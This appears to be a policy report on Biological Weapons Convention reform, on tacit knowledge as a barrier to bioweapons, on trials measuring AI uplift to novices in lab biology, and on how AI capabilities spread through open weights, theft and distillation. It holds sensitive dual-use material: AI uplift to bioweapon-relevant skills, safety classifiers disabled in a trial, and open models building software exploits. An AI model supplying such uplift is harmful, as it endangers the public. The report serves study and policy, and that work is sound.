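The plan for an international organisation to oversee the Convention failed with the protocol in 2001. Since then the parties have created a small support unit, revised their yearly reports, and spent almost four years negotiating a package of modest reforms. A possible explanation for the slow pace is lock-in, where an institution's early weakness makes it harder to strengthen later. Supporters of a treaty with few staff, little money and no way to outvote an objector have few means of strengthening it.

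### Four officials and a yearly form

The parties created the BWC Implementation Support Unit in 2006. It organises their meetings, collects their yearly reports, encourages other countries to join, and keeps a database of requests for and offers of help. The unit works from the UN disarmament office in Geneva, but the parties pay all its costs. In 2022 they raised its staff from three to four. They have had to renew its mandate at every review conference since 2006.

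The Convention's budget appears to be roughly 2 million dollars a year, based on UNODA's estimate that Israel would owe 11,922 dollars if it joined. This assumes that the parties divide their costs on a scale similar to that of the UN's regular budget, of which Israel pays about 0.6%. The OPCW (2025) approved 82.9 million euros for 2026, some forty times as much. That includes 33.2 million for verification, and the plan provides for 210 inspections under the article covering the chemical industry. The OPCW has money troubles too, with 32 members behind on their payments, but it can still send out inspectors.

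Donors pay for much of the practical help that countries receive under the Convention. According to UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention*, the EU has given more than 14 million euros since 2006, mostly for work in developing countries. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) describes a grant of 4.5 million Canadian dollars that will run until 2029. The grant will help governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific write laws and fill in their yearly reports, but it won't pay for anyone to check those reports.

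The confidence-building measures are yearly reports that the parties agreed on in 1986 and last revised in 2011. By 15 April each government should describe the previous year's activity at its relevant laboratories, its biodefence programme and any unusual outbreaks of disease. It should also report on its laws, vaccine plants, past weapons programmes and efforts to encourage scientists to publish. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, the highest number until then. The share of parties that report has risen for most of a decade, but about four in ten still file nothing.

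Each government decides whether to publish its report. In the year that the Georgetown article on AI verification examined, about two-thirds of the governments that filed a report restricted access to it. No international official checks whether the reports are true. The reports also contain too little detail for anyone to judge compliance from them, one of the few points on which most governments agree.

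Governments can't agree on whether filing confidence-building reports is voluntary. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) describes delegates repeating old positions in August 2025, with some saying that the reports are optional and others that a political commitment carries some obligation to take part. Several supported making the reports compulsory. But Bhutan said that smaller countries mainly lack the resources to file, and a legal duty would not give them any. Longer forms would give other governments more information, but fewer governments would probably complete them.

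At the same session the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini complained of "a complete imbalance between the risk that we are facing" and the money governments had provided. He had presided over the 2022 review conference, which started the current attempt at reform.

### Sixty days to agree on a report

The 2022 conference took place in Geneva ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and only weeks after the Security Council had rejected Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories. It still reached consensus. The parties set up the Working Group, open to all of them, and gave it seven topics:

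- international cooperation under Article X
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws and other domestic measures
- help for countries endangered by a violation
- organisation and finance

The conference also decided to develop two permanent bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms. One would advise on science and technology, and the other would help countries obtain assistance with peaceful biology. The Working Group was to design both. It had 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026, and the conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group must adopt its final report by consensus, and the parties will decide what to do with the report at the next review conference, in 2027.

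For two years the group mostly discussed ideas. In July 2025 its chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, circulated a first combined draft, which delegates again called the rolling text. By December he had a 29-page draft final report. According to CBW Events, delegates had only reached page 21 by the last day of the session. They adopted a procedural report that listed details such as meeting dates and the papers governments had submitted, and agreed to meet again in February.

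The drafts since then show text in green if delegates have accepted it in a formal meeting, and in yellow if they have accepted it only in informal talks.

| Session | Days used by the end, out of 60 | Share of the draft agreed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 45 | About half, counting green only |
| February 2026 | 50 | 75%, counting green and yellow |
| August 2026 | 55 | 93.5%, counting green and yellow |

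The first figure isn't fully comparable with the others because it leaves out yellow text, but delegates still made progress. In CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), Meyer puts the share of green and yellow text at about 60% when the February session opened, so delegates agreed on another 15% of the draft in five days.

The percentages may overstate how close the group is to success. Delegates settle easy paragraphs first, and Meyer warned in February that the remaining ones might be the hardest. Agreement on any paragraph is also provisional. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a government may abandon its earlier positions if the parties fail to agree on the whole document. The informal agreements proved fragile at the start of the August session, when Meyer tried to turn yellow text green. One delegation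 objected to the first paragraph, and others then objected to several more. Meyer closed the meeting early and told everyone to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

The talks moved faster the next day, and the day after that delegates split into small groups that met in parallel. By the end of the week they had settled the section on confidence-building measures and almost all the remaining points on what future verification talks might cover. The parallel meetings put smaller delegations at a disadvantage, because many have only one person available and could not follow several groups at once.

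The result is still pending, as the Working Group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, followed by the parties' annual meeting from 14 to 16 December.

### What the governments still disagree about

The Working Group's draft proposes another working group in which governments would discuss verification. The current group is not negotiating an inspectorate, and much of the argument has been about what the new group may discuss. Even if the current group fully succeeds in December, the 2027 conference would still have to accept the proposal, the new group would have to agree on measures, and each government would have to ratify any resulting treaty. The parties reached a similar stage in 1991, when they commissioned the VEREX study, and ten years later they still had no protocol.

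Governments disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. Some would also accept voluntary measures, such as reviews in which countries examine one another's arrangements, and see them as a way to try out ideas. Others see voluntary measures as a distraction from a formal system. Insisting on binding measures lets a government support verification in principle while refusing everything available in the meantime. But accepting a mixture could leave the parties with only the voluntary measures.

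The United States raised questions about the words "legally binding" in August, less than a year after President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the Convention. India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. The Dutch facilitator found a partial compromise by borrowing language from Article I.

Some governments want the two new mechanisms to decide everything by consensus. Others fear that one country could then block ordinary business, such as setting up a temporary group of scientists to study a new technique. Delegates have also disagreed about using a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline.

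Governments also disagree about whether the annual meeting should be able to make substantive decisions or whether only the review conference should. If only the review conference can, the parties will be able to change course only about once every five years. Meyer warned in August that if the 2027 conference merely started another process, some reforms might have to wait until 2032. On the first day, he set aside the questions of consensus and the annual meeting's role so that delegates could make progress on other issues.

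In the Working Group, states still disagree about how to reconcile Article III's limits on transfers with Article X's promise of peaceful cooperation. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence. Economic sanctions, which delegates call unilateral coercive measures, have made the disagreement harder to resolve. In August the group agreed on one paragraph about transfer restrictions by referring back to what earlier review conferences had said, but some details remained unresolved.

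The preprint *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that without a protocol or an institution to interpret Article X, each country decides for itself what its duty to cooperate requires. The proposed assistance mechanism would give importing countries a place to press their requests. That helps explain why negotiators keep it closely matched with the scientific mechanism, even arranging the paragraphs of the two texts in parallel.

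Funding the mechanism is another problem. India recalled that contributions to the assistance fund were originally to be compulsory, and that negotiators had made them voluntary to win agreement. In August the United States objected to wording that would let non-parties such as the EU contribute. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to give money itself if the EU could not. CBW Events notes that delegates have rarely asked how the mechanism would attract new money, without which it would do little in practice.

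The parties agreed in 2022 to meet for three days every year to manage the budget, oversee the support unit and follow up on their decisions, but they have not held a full meeting since. Russia objects to the terms on which observers may take part, and the meeting cannot adopt its rules of procedure without consensus on those terms. The meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 therefore did little more than set dates for the following year.

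The 2025 meeting opened and closed on the same day. Its chair, Ambassador Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended it for 20 minutes to look for a way around the objection, and CBW Events recounts that delegates waited 90 minutes before learning that there was none. About a dozen delegations then spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. Many submitted their planned speeches in writing. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that 119 delegations took part, and that the EU, the World Health Organization and the IAEA were among those applying to observe.

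The dispute has spread to the reforms. Russia also objected to a proposal to let large donors observe the small group that runs the assistance mechanism.

### How much does the consensus rule explain?

The consensus rule lets a single government keep the Convention weak, as the United States did with the protocol in 2001 and Russia has done at the annual meetings. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, says that only a few delegations are holding up the Working Group, and names Iran and Russia as the two that have raised objections in recent sessions. He also wonders how many of the diplomats who now defend consensus know what their predecessors said about the rule when it ended the protocol talks.

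However, the consensus rule doesn't explain why governments object or why they sometimes agree. The parties created the yearly reports, the support unit and the Working Group by consensus. The governments holding up agreement have also changed, and they aren't always the expected ones. In August, only the United States refused a compromise on how to reflect geography and gender when choosing scientific experts. At another point, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a proposal.

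The consensus rule has most clearly held back the Convention's routine business, where a majority vote would have settled the rules for observers and allowed the parties to discuss their own budget. A majority vote could not have put inspectors in every country, because no majority can make a government ratify a protocol. If the other countries had finished the text without the United States in 2001, they might have had a useful inspectorate, but it would have had no access to the largest biodefence programme in the world.

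Another treaty with the same rule has had similar trouble. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and NetNewsLedger's *UN weapons talks continue to 2028 without binding rules on autonomous systems* (2026) notes that any participating state can block an agreement there. In November 2026 its parties agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but would not commit to making it legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It adds that disputes over procedure kept the conference from reviewing how governments were carrying out the existing treaty. The resemblance suggests that the biological treaty's problems don't come only from biology. But Russia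 and the United States take part in both sets of talks, so the comparison can't separate the rule's effect from that of their rivalry.

### How much does great-power hostility explain?

Hostility between Russia and Western countries helps explain the lack of progress in the past few years. The blocked annual meetings all came after Russia invaded Ukraine. Iran has also raised its own conflicts in Geneva. When the August session opened, the only working paper was Iran's, on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. A week earlier, Russian and Iranian ministers had agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums and had mentioned the Convention by name.

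Hostility between Russia and the United States makes agreement harder but doesn't reliably prevent it. Their relations were much better in 2001, when the protocol failed, than in 2022, when the Working Group began.

The OPCW shows that an existing institution can also keep working when relations between its members are bad. In October 2026 the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was the greatest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The agenda for the same meeting included a budget review and a plan for a network of laboratories to analyse biological toxins. The following month, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, the organisation's members opened their annual conference with a general debate, work on the 2027 budget, and elections to the council. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have not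 managed a comparable meeting since 2022, although most also belong to the chemical treaty.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does not need consensus for every decision. When Ukraine asked it to investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons on Ukrainian territory, CBW Magazine (2025) reported that a majority of member states might have to support the request, so Russia could oppose it but had no veto. The OPCW also has a permanent staff and a budget that remain in place when its members disagree.

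The contrast with the chemical weapons treaty is the best evidence for lock-in. That treaty's negotiators secured an organisation, the OPCW, in the early 1990s, when international relations were unusually good, and it has survived since those relations worsened. The biological treaty's supporters missed that period and have had to seek each improvement separately, often in worse conditions. However, the evidence comes from only two treaties, and chemical weapons were easier to inspect, so some of the OPCW's strength may come from that difference rather than from its strong start.

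### Is the Convention locked in?

The Convention's weakness also seems to make it harder to strengthen in some smaller ways. Diplomats change posts every few years, and the Convention has only a tiny staff to preserve what they learn. Before the 2022 conference, various people and organisations worked hard to teach delegates how scientific advisory bodies work. Guthrie found that by February 2026 perhaps a handful of those delegates were still attending, and some of the newcomers' speeches showed the loss of knowledge. The parties also cannot easily repair their institution at annual meetings that close after a day.

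The Convention can be strengthened, and in some ways it has been since 2001. Its support unit was created in 2006 and has grown since. More governments file reports than ever, and verification is back on the agenda after 21 years. The parties have also agreed on more than nine-tenths of a draft text that, if adopted, would create two new bodies and provide a place to debate inspection. Neither these changes nor the draft amounts to verification.

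A weaker version of the lock-in argument fits the record better. Governments can agree on changes that demand little of them, but they have not agreed on any that would let outsiders judge their compliance. Lock-in explains only part of this, because some governments would resist inspection even if the Convention had a large staff and majority voting. The Convention's institutions make it easy for them to resist, since they seldom have to persuade anyone else.

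A failure in December could undo part of the progress. Bencini told delegates in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding" and that they would not repeat what they had achieved in 2022. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. CBW Events reports that some delegates, speaking for themselves, have begun to ask whether another forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It contains nothing like Article X, so negotiators could avoid the argument about balancing the two mechanisms. The Protocol could help governments investigate a suspected attack, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would give them no basis for inspecting a secret laboratory.

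## How much has tacit knowledge slowed the spread of biological weapons?

Biological weapons have stayed rare even though nobody inspects for compliance with the treaty that bans them. The norm against them and their doubtful military value may explain part of this, but the weapons may also be hard to make. The materials are common and scientists publish most of the underlying research, so any difficulty would have to lie mainly in the skill required.

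Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and by working with others, not from written instructions. If a shortage of skill has kept these weapons rare, the Convention deserves less credit for their rarity than it seems to, and a technology that supplied the skill could quickly make them more common.

### Why instructions are not enough

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that people know more than they can put into words. A recipe can tell a baker to knead dough until it feels right, but the baker learns what that feels like only by handling a lot of dough. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a laboratory safety specialist uses the term for what they learned in nearly three decades on the job.

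Sociologists of science found the same thing in research laboratories. In the early 1970s Harry Collins followed British groups trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit judgement that people carry in their heads. If every country stopped designing them and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a government that wanted them back would have to redo much of the work of inventing them.

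An American experiment in the 1960s counts against part of this. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, picked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified information and asked for a credible bomb design. They produced one, but nobody asked them to build it, so the experiment tested only how far reading can take a good physicist towards a design.

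Biology probably depends on tacit knowledge even more. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and handling. In her view, a lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier to making biological weapons.

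Her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* locates this knowledge in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have habits that make an experiment work, sometimes without knowing it, and a colleague may have to work beside them for a long time to learn those habits. A team knows things that no single member fully knows, and this shared knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's routines and division of work can help people learn from one another or prevent it. If she is right, a government that steals a manual or hires one defector gets only part of what it needs.

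Vogel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, studied how American analysts judge the threat of biological weapons. One of her cases is the mobile laboratories where American intelligence wrongly believed Iraq was making such weapons. Patel, reporting on Vogel's talk about the book, writes that Vogel thinks analysts concentrate on knowledge that people can write down and forget the tacit knowledge a programme also requires.

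### Two programmes that struggled

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is a transfer inside the Soviet Union. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon, and the government assigned production to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff had samples and extensive written instructions, but they still needed five years to produce the weapon.

The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and skills took another three years of testing, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. She reports that a plant assigned to produce a smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

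Conditions favoured this transfer, since both sites worked for the same government, money was plentiful, and the designers could travel to the plant. A foreign government working from stolen documents would probably need longer. However, the Soviet plant eventually succeeded, so the lack of skill delayed a determined state without stopping it. Much of what outsiders know about such programmes also comes from the scientists who worked in them, and they may overrate how much depended on people like themselves.

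Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had money and some trained scientists, though far fewer than a state would have. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to make and spread biological weapons, but nobody is known to have died as a result. It was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

In an article also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that problems with work organisation and management held back Aum and South Africa's small state programme much as they held back larger programmes. Secrecy makes these problems worse by restricting the spread of knowledge within a programme. A group in hiding also can't easily ask outside experts why an experiment failed.

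But we can't tell from Aum's failure which kind of knowledge the sect lacked. Its members may not have had the hands-on skill, or they may have made mistakes that a well-informed adviser would have caught. The distinction matters for AI because a chatbot can advise someone but can't practise the lab work for them.

A shortage of skill can't explain why most countries have no biological weapons, because most governments, judging by Carus's count, never started a programme. But some may have decided against one because they expected to fail. A shortage of skill has probably held terrorists back more. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. That scientist already had the expertise that Aum had to develop for itself.

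If skill is the bottleneck, inspectors could be useful even when they find nothing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum as cases where the threat of a visit by inspectors or police could lead a programme to stop work temporarily, move equipment, or destroy documents and stocks. Such interruptions are especially damaging to work with delicate organisms, so she wants the Convention to include on-site inspections. Mahley's 2001 objection that inspectors would miss a careful violator doesn't rebut this argument, because the inspections would still slow the violator down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't estimate how much time a programme would lose.

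She also favours export controls, partly because they force a secret programme to buy equipment from several suppliers and then work out how to make it fit together.

### Do kits, machines and contractors replace skill?

Since the 1980s people have predicted that each new biological technology would remove the need for skill, a process known as deskilling. Biologists now use kits for many jobs they used to do from scratch, leave some to machines, and pay companies to do others. Some firms make DNA to order, although many screen their orders for dangerous sequences. A customer who buys a step as a service may need very little skill, because the supplier does the work.

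In a paper on tacit knowledge and biological weapons, Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has also partly eroded the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. This is plausible because a video can show things that are hard to describe in a manual.

Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, goes further in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, arguing that AI is breaking down the barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. He cites a 2025 project in which scientists used an AI model to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Many worked, and some outperformed natural viruses of the same family. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly do some design work by themselves, so a wider range of people could use specialised biological software.

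Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new tools create problems that require new expertise to solve, according to a George Mason University summary of her argument (2024). Someone has to set up an automated laboratory, notice when it is producing bad results, and fix it. In Moulange's example, AI supplied the designs, but scientists still built and tested the viruses in a laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

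This reply is right about tools in general, but it doesn't show that the total amount of skill required stays the same. The skills a new tool requires are usually easier than the ones it replaces, or nobody would buy it. A better defence of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position is that companies develop kits and services for steps with many paying customers. Turning an organism into a weapon takes several further stages, each requiring different expertise. Deskilling has probably gone much further in the ordinary biology early in the process than in the stages that only a weapons programme needs.

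### Can AI supply the missing skill?

Unlike a kit, a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions when an experiment goes wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the same result as an example of AI providing some kinds of tacit knowledge.

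AI also helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

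*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether help from AI models carries over to physical laboratory work. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had their safety classifiers switched off.

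For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

The researchers had expected many more successes and a large benefit from AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that forecasters surveyed before the results came out had expected the same. These forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction.

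| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI models might have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

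The AI group did get further, with more people than the internet group reaching each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Its clearest advantage was in growing human cells and keeping them alive, a routine skill in medical research. In the AI group 69% succeeded at this, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

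The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices in the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. This supports Revill and Jefferson, since novices could learn some of the skill that experts had considered tacit from videos. The low completion rate for the full core sequence, however, supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

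All the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real group would have to arrange all of this itself, probably in secret.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a lack of practical skill only partly explains why the novices failed. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

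The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that most had failed in the laboratory. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 12 out of 29, or 41%.

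So the AI models' frequent mistakes explain some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect newer trials could find a larger benefit. This seriously weakens the case that the 2025 result proves a lasting barrier. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 29 may also have been more capable than the others to begin with. If so, better advice would not have raised everyone's success rate to the 41% that this group achieved.

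*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more from better advice than novices would, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of novices provides little evidence about these users, who are also more likely than novices to start a weapons programme.

The newest models still have trouble with some of the judgement that experiments require. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria on average. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a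 novice usually couldn't. The test is small, though, and each agent attempted each task only once.

AI developers have tested planning more than laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes that earlier trials found AI gave notable help with plans for acquiring biological weapons, a finding that contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. This comparison can show whether Beam adds to the existing danger, but not how large that danger is.

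Reflection acknowledges that the trial's result was not statistically significant and that the trial did not test laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. Nobody seems to have published a hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models. Reflection says its own laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

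## Does AI spread more easily because model weights can be copied?

Making a working pathogen from its published genetic sequence is difficult and takes laboratory skill. In 2002 experienced virologists at Stony Brook in New York proved it was possible by making infectious poliovirus from its published sequence. But few of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial managed the core steps.

Model weights are a finished product, so anyone who copies them, along with the software to run them, has a model as capable as the original without needing to know how the developer trained it. By contrast, the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk took five years to reproduce another institute's weapon. In this respect, comparing AI to biotechnology makes AI look easier to control than it is.

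A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer the file in about 2 hours and 13 minutes, and a ten-gigabit connection can do it in about 13 minutes. The file also fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A company can make its weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. By the same arithmetic, sending out a copy at one megabit per second would take about 93 days, which gives someone time to notice. A company with many customers would need a higher limit because the model's answers also have to leave, but text takes up very little space compared with the weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun restricting outgoing data in this way. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying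 the weights out on a drive, or a company from publishing its own weights.

### Four ways a capability spreads

A developer can release a model's weights, or someone can steal them. A rival can also train a new model on the original's answers or develop the same ability independently.

| Route | What the recipient needs | What the recipient gets | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | An internet connection, and hardware to run the model | An exact copy | No. The developer can take down its own page, but not other people's copies |
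| Theft | Access to the developer's computers, or help from an employee | An exact copy | Only if the authorities find every copy before the thief passes one on |
| Training on another model's answers | Many answers from the original, a model to train, and chips | An imitation, often better in some areas than others | No. The developer can close the accounts involved, but the new model remains |
| Independent discovery | Skilled researchers, data and a lot of compute | A different model with similar abilities | No. There is no copy to recall, though limits on compute can slow the work |

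In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, its first major language model, to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public message board. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating. Theft by a government would be harder to prevent than a leak like this. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's defences and concluded that keeping out the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

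Distillation is training a model on another model's answers, and developers disagree about how well it works. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum which claimed that models distilled without permission do not match the original's full performance, though they may appear to on selected tests. Lebovic replies that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

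Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, fits the White House's view better. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That is plausible, because a closed model that refuses to write attacks gives a rival no examples to imitate.

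But a rival can develop the missing ability itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to trusted defenders. It called the model the first able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments, so the company probably did not rely on distillation alone.

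Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an outside test supports their findings. The test appears in *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It used security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly 1,000 dollars each.

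### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The usual method is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the time between the two.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a later Epoch AI study, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, cover only hacking. CAISI (2026) assessed a single model, GLM-5.2. The newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), are as of 3 December.

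| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 for the best American one, Amazon Ergo |

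These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its July result meant that open models were catching up. But Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and a month later it was 93 days behind because no better open model had replaced it.

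Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap and that it is almost twice as large on private tests. Developers may have prepared for the public tests. But the post acknowledges that private testers often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and that poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are.

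Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could widen to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. Companies can also stop releasing their best models. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

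For safety, how far open models lag behind closed ones matters less than whether an open model can already do serious harm. Once it can, further progress in closed models makes it less dangerous only where the newer models help defenders.

### What still slows the spread

Running a large model takes hardware that most people don't own. A user would need about eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, just to hold the one-terabyte model in the example. @IT describes running Kimi K3 on one's own machine as unrealistic.

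Renting is much easier. AISI had models attack a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for a closed Claude model. GLM-5.2 completed about a third of the attack on average. Hosting companies can refuse suspicious customers, but they can't stop someone who runs a model on their own chips.

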